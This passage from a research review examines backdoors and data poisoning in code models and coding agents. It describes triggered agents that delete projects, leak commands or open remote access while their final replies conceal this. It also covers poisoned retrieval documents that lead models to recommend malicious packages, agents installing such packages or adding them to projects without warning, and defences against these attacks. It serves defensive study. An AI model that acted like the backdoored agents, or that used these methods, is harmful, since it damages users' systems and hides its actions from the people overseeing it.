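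SABER compares its attack with two older attacks on language models, RIPPLe and BadPre, which insert rare words at random. A rare word stands out in a request more than a bold one does, because people often put important words in bold. In SABER, the link between the bold word and the altered operator also gives the model a pattern that fits the meaning of the request.

The main target was COTTON, a small planning model trained on 9,000 examples. *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences from the same group at Nanjing, gives SABER's success rates on two sets of programming problems. An attack succeeds if the model writes the altered plan.

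| Share of training examples poisoned | HumanEval-CoT | OpenEval-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (about 360) | 52.38% | 59.09% |
| 6% (about 540) | 80.95% | 72.73% |

The two sets contain 164 and 178 problems, but the percentages match only totals of 21 and 22, probably because only that many problems had an operator that the attack could change. A single problem therefore moves the rate by almost five percentage points, and the highest rate, 17 out of 21, has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 92 percent. The attack clearly works on the planning model, but the test is far too small to justify reporting the rates to decimal places.

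A wrong plan is harmful only if it leads to wrong code. Jin and colleagues gave the plans to four code-writing models, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen, each with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models' scores are also consistent with sets of 21 and 22 problems, apparently the same ones, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of correct programs. The totals are for all four models.

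| Input to the code-writing model | Correct programs out of 172 |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 75 |
| Request and plan from the clean model | 82 |
| Request and plan from the poisoned model | 79 |

Poisoning the planner reduced the number of correct programs by three in 172. Good plans had added only seven correct programs, so these code models evidently relied very little on the plan and could often solve the problem from the request. On this evidence, the 81 percent success rate for altered plans is a very poor measure of how much code the attack would damage. A code model that depended more on its plan would be a better test.

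The trigger also limits the attacker, who cannot control when a stranger will bold a particular word. Changing an operator tends to make a program give wrong answers, which ordinary tests can catch, whereas a program with an insecure encryption mode still gives the right ones. In SABER's test of concealment, three students judged whether the requests looked suspicious but did not judge the generated code, so the study doesn't show whether a reviewer would spot the altered operator.

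Jin and colleagues' defence looks for suspicious examples in the training data and replaces their plans. It reduced successful attacks from 17 to 4 out of 21 on one set and from 16 to 8 out of 22 on the other. It requires access to the training data, which people who download a finished planning model usually don't have.

### Larger models and agents

Outsiders have no access to the training data or training process of the largest commercial models. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) gives this as the reason recent research has turned to attacks on customised models and on models already in use. One example is *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai that also includes researchers at Alibaba, Singapore Management University and Deakin University in Australia. The team tested coding agents built on five closed models and counted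 an attack as successful if the agent carried out a destructive operation such as deleting a database. Because they could not retrain the models, they attacked the agent's plans, memory or tools instead. Success rates ranged from 1 to 98 percent, depending on the attack and the model.

Attackers can still use training to plant backdoors in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers improve agents by training them on recordings of successful work, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the recordings, through a base model that already contains one, or through the environment in which the developer collects the data. A small number of poisoned recordings made an agent leak confidential user information in over 80 percent of trials. That experiment used general tests of agents rather than software projects.

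The most detailed comparison for coding agents is *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a US study from Microsoft and Northeastern University in Boston, which is unrelated to the university of the same name in Shenyang. The study planted backdoors in two open-weight Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a phrase in material the agent reads while working, such as a file name or the contents of a file. When the phrase appeared, the model requested a harmful action and the agent's host program carried it out, without anyone having to accept a suggestion or run a finished program.

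The experiments covered three actions: deleting the project, leaking the user's commands, and giving the attacker remote access to the computer. The table shows how often the whole attack worked in five open-source projects that were not used in training.

| Action | Model size | Success at 25% poisoning rate | Success at 50% poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project | 4 billion | 63.4% | 84.4% |
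| Delete the project | 9 billion | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leak commands | 4 billion | 32.7% | 94.8% |
| Leak commands | 9 billion | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Give remote access | 4 billion | 44.3% | 89.7% |
| Give remote access | 9 billion | 57.9% | 89.0% |

Without the trigger, the models almost never took the harmful action. The highest rate in these tests was 5 percent, for one action on the larger model.

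Syros and colleagues used unusually high poisoning rates, although they calculated them relative to the clean examples only. They also added an equal number of harmless counterparts to the poisoned examples, so at a rate of 50 percent, a quarter of the final training set was poisoned. Even at the lower rate, the attacks succeeded at least 86 percent of the time on new tasks similar to the training data. The higher rate made a difference in unfamiliar projects. Most of the Chinese experiments on small models drew their test cases from the same data set as the training examples, so they may overstate how well a backdoor would work elsewhere.

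The success rate also depended on the host program. Syros and colleagues prepared the poisoned examples for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the attack succeeded in 97 percent of trials with the smaller model and 91 percent with the larger one. The rates were 74 and 77 percent in Pi, an open-source agent, and 37 and 63 percent in OpenAI's Codex, which represents commands differently. An attacker can also deliberately restrict the backdoor to one host program. When it was tied to a tool specific to Claude Code, it worked in 63 and 95 percent of trials with the tool available, and never without it. Schuster and colleagues targeted their attack in a similar way, but used text that identifies a project rather than the software people use.

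A backdoored model also has to be good enough that people want to use it. Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary coding, so Syros and colleagues trained them further on harmless tasks. The backdoor survived, and its success rate on the smaller model rose slightly, from 94.8 to 96.2 percent. Ordinary coding ability recovered less evenly than their summary of "most or all" suggests. On a test of command-line work, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0 to 24.1 percent with the backdoor, then rose to 35.6 percent after the further training. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real reported bugs, the larger model's score fell from 54.3 to 47.4 percent and was still 47.3 percent after the further training. It comes close to the original score only if one excludes runs that exceeded the time limit.

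Both backdoored models wrote in their reasoning that they had seen the trigger and were about to act on it, so someone reading the reasoning as it appeared could have stopped the agent. But in the example Syros and colleagues give, the agent's final reply mentions only the task the user requested, and a person who checked only that reply would not learn of the attack. When the researchers removed the passages about the trigger from the reasoning in the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1 percent for the smaller model and to zero for the larger one.

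## Tests of methods for finding poisoned code and backdoors

A developer who suspects poisoning can check the training data or examine the finished model. Chen and colleagues write that most defences against backdoors in code models involve removing outliers from the training data and retraining the model. This can work because a trigger has to recur and stand out for the model to learn it, which may also make it visible to a defender.

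### Spectral signatures

The method of spectral signatures comes from research on image models. It needs a model that has already trained on the suspect data. If the model sorts code into classes, the defender goes through these steps separately for each class:

1. Use the model to represent each example as a vector.
2. Calculate the mean of the vectors and subtract it from each one.
3. Find the main direction of variation, the line along which the centred vectors spread out most.
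4. Score each example by its squared projection on that line: score = ((vector − mean) · *v*)², where *v* has length 1 and points along the line.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones.

In an invented case with five functions and vectors of only two numbers, the mean is (2, 2):

| Function | Vector | Centred vector | Score |
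|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| C | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| E, poisoned | (6, 2) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squared horizontal components of the centred vectors add up to 22 and the squared vertical components to 2, so the main direction is horizontal and *v* = (1, 0). E has the highest score. A defender who removes the two highest-scoring functions also removes D, a harmless function.

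The method fails if unpoisoned code samples differ from each other more than the poison makes samples differ. Suppose A and B were at (1, −3) and (1, 7), perhaps because one is much longer than the other. The main direction would then be vertical, A and B would each score 25, and E would score 0. Researchers applying the method to code therefore usually combine the ten strongest directions.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether this usual setting is a good one. The team is not Chinese and works in the United States, Singapore and Australia. They poisoned models that summarise Python functions, using three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time. They tried 28 settings against each attack, varying the number of directions, the model that computes the vectors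 and the share of data removed. They then retrained the model on the remaining data and measured the attack's success again.

At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the usual setting stopped all three attacks completely. The table shows the attack success rates at higher poisoning rates.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | After the usual setting | After the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 5% | 98% | 28% |
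| Fixed dead code | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Varied dead code | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Varied dead code | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Names chosen to suit each function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Names chosen to suit each function | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting was not the best against six of the nine attacks, and that the best setting lowered the success rate of those six by an average of 42 percentage points. For one of the six, however, both settings reduced the success rate to zero. They also picked the best setting after seeing the results, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the usual setting should remove 7.5 percent of the data while the alternatives remove 10 or 15 percent, so part of the gain may come from deleting more data.

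Their clearest advice is to use ten or more directions when poisoning is light. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time on average when the defender used ten or more directions, and 98 percent of the time with three or fewer. A small amount of poison probably contributes too little to the overall variation to show up in the first few directions. For heavier poisoning they recommend three or fewer, but the average improvement was 6 percentage points at a 5 percent rate and 2 points at 10 percent, well within the margins of error.

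Defenders rarely know the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues suggest looking for a model that does suspiciously well on test data from the same source as its training data. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the summary quality score rose from about 18 to 26 because the test data contained the attacker's sentence and the model had learned to repeat it.

They also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples a method catches, poorly predicts protection. Its rank correlation with actual protection was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. For example, if an attacker poisons 10 percent of 250,000 functions, even a filter with 90 percent recall leaves 2,500 poisoned ones. An attack at a 1 percent rate poisons just as many, and it succeeded every time without a defense.

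The results above are all for CodeBERT and CodeT5. On Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, even the tuned setting left attack success rates of 12.5, 50 and 100 percent for the three triggers at a 1 percent poisoning rate. The test may have been very small, since all the rates reported for this model are multiples of 12.5 percent.

### KillBadCode and the predictability of code

Code is very repetitive, so even a simple statistical model can often predict the next token (a word, symbol or part of a name). A trigger interrupts these patterns. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents KillBadCode, a detector based on this idea. The team is from Nanjing University and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and includes three of the researchers who designed BADCODE.

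KillBadCode uses a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it. Perplexity measures how badly such a model predicts a piece of code:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If four tokens each have a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Inserting a trigger with a probability of 1/1,024 raises the perplexity to about 12 if the other probabilities stay the same, and deleting the trigger brings it back to 4.

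The detector works as follows:

1. It trains the 4-gram model on about 2,000 functions known to be clean.
2. In each suspect function, it deletes one token at a time and records any fall in perplexity (in practice, in its logarithm).
3. It adds up the falls for each token across the whole data set.
4. It treats the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers and removes every function that contains one.

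The third step matters because a harmless but rare token can stand out more than the trigger in a single function. In one example, deleting the token "hex" helped more than deleting the trigger, but across the data set the trigger had the larger total.

The tests covered five kinds of poisoning in four tasks, with 1 percent of the training data poisoned. The false alarm rate is the share of clean functions that a method flagged.

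| Task | KillBadCode: recall, false alarms, time | Spectral signatures: recall, false alarms, time |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 100%, 10.1%, 20 minutes | 26%, 13.2%, 36 minutes |
| Clone detection | 100%, 9.1%, 21 minutes | 1%, 3.1%, 4.5 hours |
| Code search | 100%, 6.1%, 43 minutes | 7%, 8.9%, 7.7 hours |
| Code repair | 100%, 2.0%, 5 minutes | 1%, 3.2%, 24.8 hours |

KillBadCode is fast because its small model trains in seconds, whereas spectral signatures require a fully trained code model. Given what Le and colleagues found, spectral signatures might have had higher recall with other settings.

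Precision, the share of flagged functions that really are poisoned, ranged from 78 to 100 percent in the paper. These figures fit a test set in which half of the functions are poisoned, but the attacks altered only 1 percent of the training data. In defect detection, that means about 219 poisoned functions and 21,635 clean ones. With false alarms at 10.1 percent, KillBadCode would remove all 219 along with about 2,180 clean functions:

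precision = 219 ÷ (219 + 2,180) ≈ 9 percent

Removing so much clean code barely affected the defect detector, whose accuracy fell from 61.9 to 61.7 percent. The attack success rate fell from 99 to 34 percent, close to the 31 percent that a clean model produces through its own mistakes. KillBadCode is therefore a good filter for a developer with code to spare. But a flag is very weak evidence against whoever wrote the function, especially since the method always selects its top ten tokens, even in a data set that nobody has poisoned.

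Sun and colleagues also tested whether harmless dead code looks suspicious. They compared 20 clean functions that already contained dead code with 20 into which they had inserted it. The existing dead code made functions more predictable (perplexity was 0.267 lower), probably because it fits the surrounding code, while the inserted code made them less predictable (0.150 higher). Forty functions are too few to estimate how often harmless but unusual code causes false alarms. In the main tests, the false alarm rate was highest when the attacker had renamed variables, reaching 23 percent in defect detection.

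The detector performed worse with more powerful language models. Replacing the 4-gram model with Code Llama raised the false alarm rate on one data set from 4 to 93 percent and the running time from 20 minutes to 21 hours. A large model can use distant context to predict the code around a trigger, so deleting the trigger changes little. The way the detector splits code into tokens also matters a lot. When it used CodeBERT's method, average recall in defect detection fell from 100 to 8 percent.

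### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), another joint project of the two universities, presents EliBadCode, a method for defenders who have only the finished model. For each possible answer, it searches for a short string that makes the model give that answer when the string is added to names in clean code. If one answer is far easier to force than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The defender then trains the model's last layer on clean examples, adding the reconstructed trigger to some of them while keeping the correct answers.

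Across three models, this lowered the average success rate of BADCODE in defect detection from 99.8 to 2.6 percent. The abstract reports a 0.01 percent loss of accuracy, but the detailed results show an average loss of 1.2 percentage points. Further training on the same amount of clean data without the reconstructed trigger left the success rate above 96 percent, so most of the improvement comes from finding the trigger. In code search, the attack had moved functions with the trigger from halfway down the list to about 10 percent from the top, and the defense moved them back only to about 25 percent.

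EliBadCode gave no false alarms in a test of 24 models, but only six of those models were clean, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 39 percent. Its search took 23 to 53 minutes on the three main models. The method requires access to a model's parameters, which rules out most commercial models. The largest model tested had about 1 billion parameters.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

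For *Securing Code Understanding*, researchers at Nanjing University and three other universities, one of them in Singapore, ran EliBadCode's search on models trained normally on data with no known poisoning. The search returned a trigger for all 44 combinations of model, task and target answer they tested.

Many of these natural triggers barely worked. Success rates were 1 to 22 percent for summaries and 1 to 9 percent for code repair. In defect detection they ranged from 3 percent on CodeT5 to 74 percent on UniXcoder, another small code model, compared with nearly 100 percent for planted triggers.

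Some attacks need only an ordinary variable name. For the query "Read credentials from file", CodeBERT ranked a function with a hard-coded secret key sixth. Renaming its variable "path" to "filename" raised the function to second.

The main cause seems to be bias in the training data. The researchers calculated what share of each token's appearances were in functions with the target word in their description, then compared this share with the average for all tokens:

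*z* = (share for this token − average share) ÷ standard deviation

For "filename" and the target word "file", *z* was 6.5, far above the usual outlier threshold of 3. Removing "filename" from a five-part trigger weakened it, raising the average rank from 31 to 41 percent, while removing other parts generally had little effect. But strongly biased tokens on their own worked only slightly better than random ones, so the combination matters too. Changing the training settings made almost no difference.

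BADCODE exploits the same kind of bias when it chooses its name fragments. Finding a trigger in a finished model is therefore not enough to show that someone poisoned the data. Poisoning is more likely if the trigger's success rate is near 100 percent, or if the model's vectors for code with and without the trigger are clearly separated. The researchers saw this separation in the later layers of a poisoned CodeBERT but not with natural triggers. But a weak planted backdoor could still look natural. Altered examples in the training data would be better evidence, ideally with a record of who added them.

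"Natural" describes how the model acquired the weakness, but the triggers can be quite artificial. One trigger was a variable name made of five words, one of which never appeared in the data set. Such a name is more likely to come from an attacker using a search program than from a programmer who happened to choose it.

Filtering the training data did not reliably help against natural triggers. KillBadCode raised their success rate on CodeBERT's defect detector from 38 to 44 percent. EliBadCode's retraining lowered their average success rate across three defect detectors from 37 to 3 percent, but the test used triggers that EliBadCode itself had found, so any it had missed could still work.

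### Attackers who know the defence

The KillBadCode and EliBadCode papers both test their tools against attacks designed with knowledge of how the tools work. KillBadCode's average recall fell from 100 percent to 96 percent against one such attack and 95 percent against another. After EliBadCode treated the models, the attack designed against it succeeded in at most 5 percent of trials in defect detection and 9 percent in clone detection. Le and colleagues did not test spectral signatures this way. They call one of their triggers "adaptive", but it adapts to the surrounding code, not to the defence.

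Developers of detection tools may not test them as hard as other researchers do. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), KillBadCode caught every poisoned example from the older attacks in the comparison but failed to identify the triggers of the paper's new attack. Automatic detectors also caught Ye and colleagues' meaning-preserving triggers over 25 percent less often than inserted triggers.

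## Experiments that poison the documents a code model retrieves

The defences tested so far check the training data or the finished model for poison. Even if both are clean, the model can still write harmful code if an attacker plants a document among those the coding tool retrieves. The attacker needs no access to the model or its training.

### How outside documents reach the model

Retrieval-augmented code generation usually works like this:

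1. The operator of the tool collects documents, often from public websites, cuts them into passages and stores a vector for each one.
2. When a programmer sends a request, a search model picks the passages with the closest vectors, as in neural code search.
3. Some tools use a second model to reorder these candidates.
4. The code model receives the best few passages along with the request and writes the answer.

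Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, summarise the last step as a function:

answer = model(request, retrieved passages)

The attacker changes only the retrieved passages. Retraining the model on clean data would not remove the attack, because the system retrieves the planted passage again for every request that matches it.

The attack has to meet two conditions. The search must retrieve the planted document, and the model must follow it:

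attack success rate = share of requests that retrieve the planted document × share of those in which the model follows it

The two conditions are hard to meet together, because a document that closely matches many requests may not influence the code, and one that would influence it is harmless if it never ranks high enough to be retrieved. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), *PoisonedRAG*, an earlier attack on general question-answering systems, already combined the two aims.

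### ImportSnare: a manual that recommends the wrong package

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, used poisoned documentation to make models recommend an attacker's package. All three work at the University of Hong Kong. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks a popular package, such as the Python plotting library matplotlib, and invents a similar name for a malicious one.
2. The attacker takes ordinary documentation for the real package, adds text to it, and publishes the result where the tool's operator is likely to collect it.
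3. The attacker uploads the malicious package to a registry, either before or after planting the documents.
4. A programmer asks for help with a chart. The search retrieves the poisoned passages, and the model writes code that imports the malicious package.
5. The code fails because the package is missing. The programmer installs it by name, and the attacker's code runs.

The added text has two parts, one for each condition. The first moves the search model's vector for the passage closer to its vectors for likely requests, and the second recommends the attacker's package instead of the real one.

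Ye, Su and Qian assume that the attacker can add documents to the store but cannot change or delete existing ones, and has no access to the victim's models. The attacker doesn't know the victim's exact requests but has a collection of similar ones. To simulate this, they use 80 percent of a set of programming questions to prepare the poisoned documents and the other 20 percent to test them. Both parts come from the same source, so a real attacker might predict the victim's requests less accurately. They also assume that the victim doesn't know the package's official name, reads only the model's answer, and installs whatever the code needs.

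A trial counts as a success if the answer imports the malicious package. The table gives the results for the fake matplotlib package and simple averages over all the fake names in each language.

| Model | Fake matplotlib | Python, 12 names | Rust, 5 names | JavaScript, 4 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 33% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 27% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3% | 8% | 17% | 2% |
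| DeepSeek-V3 | 27% | 17% | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 15% | 68% | 12% |

The abstract reports success rates above 50 percent for popular packages such as the plotting libraries matplotlib and seaborn. For matplotlib, only one of the six models exceeded 50 percent. For seaborn, one of the five fake names did so, on two models, and the test apparently had just 15 questions. Eight successes out of 15 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 30 to 75 percent. Oddly, the seaborn name that exceeded 50 percent contained the word "malware". Misspelled names generally did worse, which Ye, Su and Qian attribute to the models' ability to correct typos.

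For matplotlib, an average of 7.4 of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned, yet five of the six models followed them in fewer than 30 percent of answers. Retrieval limited the attack more in JavaScript, where only about two of the ten passages were poisoned, compared with four to nine in Rust. Ye, Su and Qian attribute the low JavaScript rates to the language's flexible ways of importing packages, but the small number of poisoned passages retrieved probably explains much of the effect.

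They also report that the attack can succeed when only 0.01 percent of the store is poisoned. That figure comes from a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3, in which the success rate began to rise once the poisoned share passed this level. The attack's best success rate, 68 percent for GPT-4o-mini, required a poisoning rate of 0.15 percent.

In the same experiment, the poisoned documents made up 0.01 percent of the whole store but 3 percent of the documents that mention matplotlib. The second percentage is more informative because a poisoned passage competes mainly with others on the same subject. Adding a million unrelated pages would greatly lower the first percentage without making the attack much harder.

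The attack's success depends heavily on the search model. In the main experiments, the attacker prepared the documents with the same search model that the victim used. Many tools use freely available search models, so an attacker might guess the right one, but a wrong guess lowers the success rate. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate for a fake version of pandas, a data analysis package, fell from 36 percent to 30, 15 and 1 percent with three other search models. For a fake scikit-learn, a machine learning package, it fell from 45 percent to 13 percent with one and to zero with the other two.

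An attacker without such technical skill can still sometimes succeed. When Ye, Su and Qian added only a plain recommendation to the documents and did nothing to improve their ranking, GPT-4o-mini imported the fake package in 0 to 29 percent of answers, depending on the package's name. With the full attack, it did so in 12 to 68 percent.

DeepSeek-V3 imported the fake matplotlib package more often when the questions were translated into Chinese or French. The rate was 27 percent in English, 35 percent in Chinese and 42 percent in French. It rose in Chinese even though the search retrieved fewer poisoned passages than in English.

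Ye, Su and Qian also got GitHub Copilot and Cursor to suggest a malicious package by placing poisoned code among the files the tools consult. These demonstrations show that the method can work on commercial tools, but they don't include success rates.

### Reliance on a few packages

Without retrieved documents, models repeatedly recommend a few popular packages. Ye, Su and Qian asked two models to complete a line of code that imports a machine learning package. DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn in all 100 trials, and GPT-4o chose it in 98.

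The researchers had turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so each model picked its most likely answer every time, and 100 identical answers are close to a single observation. However, they report that scikit-learn still dominated at higher levels of randomness, including with a third model, Qwen3. One prompt about one kind of package can't show how concentrated recommendations are in general, but the result is a plausible example of models strongly defaulting to one package.

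Because of this concentration, an obscure package has little chance of being recommended unless something in the input promotes it, which is why the poisoned manual matters. The concentration also lets an attacker predict which package most programmers will be told to use and imitate that package. Despite the strong preference for scikit-learn, GPT-4o imported the fake version in 39 percent of answers and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 16 percent.

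An approved list of packages would stop the attack, but checking that a package exists would not, because the attacker has published it. Ye, Su and Qian worry that approved lists would make programmers depend even more on the few packages that are already popular. They tried DeepSeek-V3 as a detector instead, but it caught only some of the attacks. It did better when it read the full input rather than only the code model's answer, but reading every input is expensive.

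### Vulnerable examples in a code store

An attacker can also plant example code with a security flaw for the model to copy. Lin, Chen and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha tested this in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025). They used 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python from real projects, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The clean knowledge base held the repaired versions, and the attacker added vulnerable ones.

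An attacker who knows the programmer's request, perhaps from a public list of planned features, plants the vulnerable functions that match it best. An attacker who doesn't know any requests instead groups the functions in the store by similarity, picks typical members of each group, and adds the vulnerable function closest to each of them.

Lin and colleagues measured the vulnerability rate:

vulnerability rate = answers that contain a security flaw ÷ all answers

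The table shows the results with Jina, a search model that compares meanings. The model received one retrieved function per request.

| Model | No poison | Known request, one planted function | Unknown requests, planted functions equal to 20% of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 29% | 48% | 36% |
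| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 25% | 44% | 32% |

One planted function raised the share of CodeLlama's generated code that was vulnerable by 19 percentage points, from 29 to 48 percent. The abstract states that a single poisoned example can compromise 48 percent of the generated code, but that figure does not subtract the 29 percent baseline. Planting nine functions for the same request raised the share only slightly further, to 53 percent.

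The attacker who doesn't know the requests had to plant about 2,400 functions for an increase of 7 points. That number isn't directly comparable with the one function per request in the first experiment, because there each request has its own store, while in the second experiment all requests share one. An attacker who wanted to affect all 12,000 requests would need many functions in either case. When the second attacker planted one function for every function in the store, CodeLlama's rate reached 52 percent, about the same as in the attack on known requests. Knowing the request mainly saves the attacker from planting functions that nobody in the target company will retrieve.

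A language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged whether the answers were vulnerable. When people checked a sample, the judge was right 72 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the programming language. In a separate test on the vulnerable and repaired functions, its scores imply that it missed 20 to 28 percent of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 12 to 19 percent of the repaired ones. Some of the 29 percent measured without poison is therefore probably false alarms. But such errors also make the difference between two rates look smaller:

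measured difference = true difference × (share of flaws caught − share of false alarms)

If the judge detects 75 percent of flaws and has a false-alarm rate of 15 percent in both conditions, a measured increase of 19 points corresponds to a true increase of about 32 points.

The attack was more effective with the more accurate search method. Jina ranked the correct function first for 79 percent of requests, while BM25, an older method that matches words, did so for 14 percent. With one function planted for a known request, Jina retrieved vulnerable code 38 percent of the time and BM25 did so 5 percent of the time. With nine planted functions, BM25 retrieved vulnerable code for 7 percent of requests, yet CodeLlama's vulnerability rate rose by 10 points. At least part of that increase must have another cause, such as variation between runs.

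The models copied some flaws more readily than others. When the retrieved function was open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page sends commands in the name of a logged-in user, 79 percent of answers were vulnerable. The figure was 36 percent for a missing check on uploaded files, the flaw in the web shop example. Lin and colleagues suggest that this check is simple enough for models to add by themselves. They also propose retrieving the second-best match, or a random choice from the best few, to make planting code a less reliable attack, but did not test either idea.

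### CodePoisonRAG: an example written for the attack

Lin and colleagues' attacker can only use existing vulnerable code, which may fit the request badly. Gadey and colleagues, at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, instead start with a safe function that does what the programmer is likely to ask for. They change the step that makes it safe and add a comment that falsely describes the code as secure. The attacker knows the task but not the exact wording of the request, and plants one function per task.

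The store again held 12,053 repaired functions from ReposVul, the collection that Lin and colleagues used. Gadey and colleagues added 85 Java and C functions with ten types of weakness among them, a poisoning rate of 0.7 percent. An attack succeeded if the search ranked the planted function in the top three and the answer contained the intended weakness. The table shows the results for Code Llama with 13 billion parameters.

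| Condition | Answers with the intended weakness |
|---|---|
| Safe functions in place of the planted ones | 25 of 85 (29%) |
| Planted functions | 79 of 85 (93%) |
| Planted functions without the false comment | 77 of 85 (91%) |
| Planted functions, requests reworded | 78 of 85 (92%) |
| Planted functions, with the CodeGuarder defence | 60 of 85 (71%) |

The false comment made almost no difference, so the model seems to have copied the code because it fitted the task. The attack succeeded 80 percent of the time on both other models, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

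CodeGuarder adds security advice to the model's input. It affects only the second condition. The search still retrieved 84 of the 85 planted functions, but the models followed them less often. The attack's success rate fell to 40 percent on Qwen and 60 percent on DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

The search retrieved all 85 planted functions when there was no defence, which is less remarkable than it sounds, since each test request describes what one of those functions does. Gadey and colleagues also tried 50 requests that the attacker had not anticipated. The search returned a planted function for eight of them, and six of those answers had the weakness:

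8/50 × 6/8 = 6/50 = 12 percent

Anticipating the task therefore matters a great deal. But once a planted function reached the model, it influenced the output nearly as often for unexpected requests (six out of eight) as for expected ones, though eight cases is a very small sample.

Gadey and colleagues report an average success rate of 97 percent for their attack and 67 percent for Lin and colleagues' across four types of weakness. Tailoring the example to the task is a sensible improvement, but the comparison favours Gadey and colleagues' method to an unknown degree because the two teams used different judges and Lin and colleagues' figures pool results from Jina and BM25. On the same Qwen answers, the main judge found an 80 percent success rate and a second one found 100 percent, so changing the judge alone can make a large difference. Gadey and colleagues also write that the earlier attack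 often needs several planted functions per request, but in Lin and colleagues' results a single one produced most of the effect.

### From a suggestion to an installation

*ImportSnare*'s success rates measure only whether the generated code imports the package. Ye, Su and Qian did not test whether programmers would then install it. There is some evidence that people install packages with unfamiliar names. According to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists — and It's Malicious* (2026), a harmless package registered under a name that models tend to invent had over 30,000 downloads in three months. But download counts can include automated scanners and mirrors, so they don't show how many people followed a model's advice.

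*PackMonitor* (2026) points out that an agent with permission to run commands can install the missing package itself when the code fails, and the attacker's code may then run in the agent's environment. The attack then doesn't require a careless programmer, but it does depend on whether the agent checks the package and whether someone has to approve the installation.

Agents differ in how they treat such a package. In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested Claude Code with poisoned documents from a local copy of Context Hub, a service that supplies agents with documentation written by volunteers. LAP blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes 240 runs, 80 for each of three Claude models. The smallest model, Haiku, added a nonexistent package to the project's list of required packages in all 80 runs and never warned the user. Sonnet added it in 35 runs and gave a warning in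 38, including some in which it added the package anyway. Opus never added the package to the list, but in 15 runs it named the package in the project's rule file, which could mislead later agents.

The test only had the agent write files, and the instructions told it to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which helps the attack. Shmueli also develops a competing product. Still, the gap between Haiku and Opus is too large to be chance, and it suggests that the results in *ImportSnare*, which tested models from early 2025 or before, may not apply to newer models.

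Stronger evidence of actual installation comes from companies' own documentation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes an Israeli startup's scan of 6,214 websites belonging to large companies and defence contractors. On 120 of the sites, files written for AI agents referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The startup registered a handful of the names and published packages that notified it when a computer ran them. The first notification came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes were involved.

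The companies had named the missing packages themselves, so the startup did not have to poison any documents. The reports don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything. But they show that agents on corporate networks install packages because a document names them, which is the step that *ImportSnare* left to the programmer.

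## Measurements of package names that models invent

*ImportSnare* relies on planted documents, but models also recommend nonexistent packages without any tampering. A model generates package names from patterns in its training data, as it does other text, without looking them up. If asked for help resizing photographs, it may combine a few words from the request into a plausible name. The installation then usually fails, and the programmer loses a few minutes.

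Slopsquatting turns this error into an attack. Help Net Security's *Package hallucination* credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. "Slop" is slang for careless AI output, and squatting means occupying a name before someone else needs it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes a chain of events that comes down to four steps:

1. The attacker sends models many programming requests and notes the recommended packages that no registry contains.
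2. The attacker registers some of these names and uploads malicious packages.
3. A programmer makes a similar request, and the model invents one of the names again.
4. The package now exists, so the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs.

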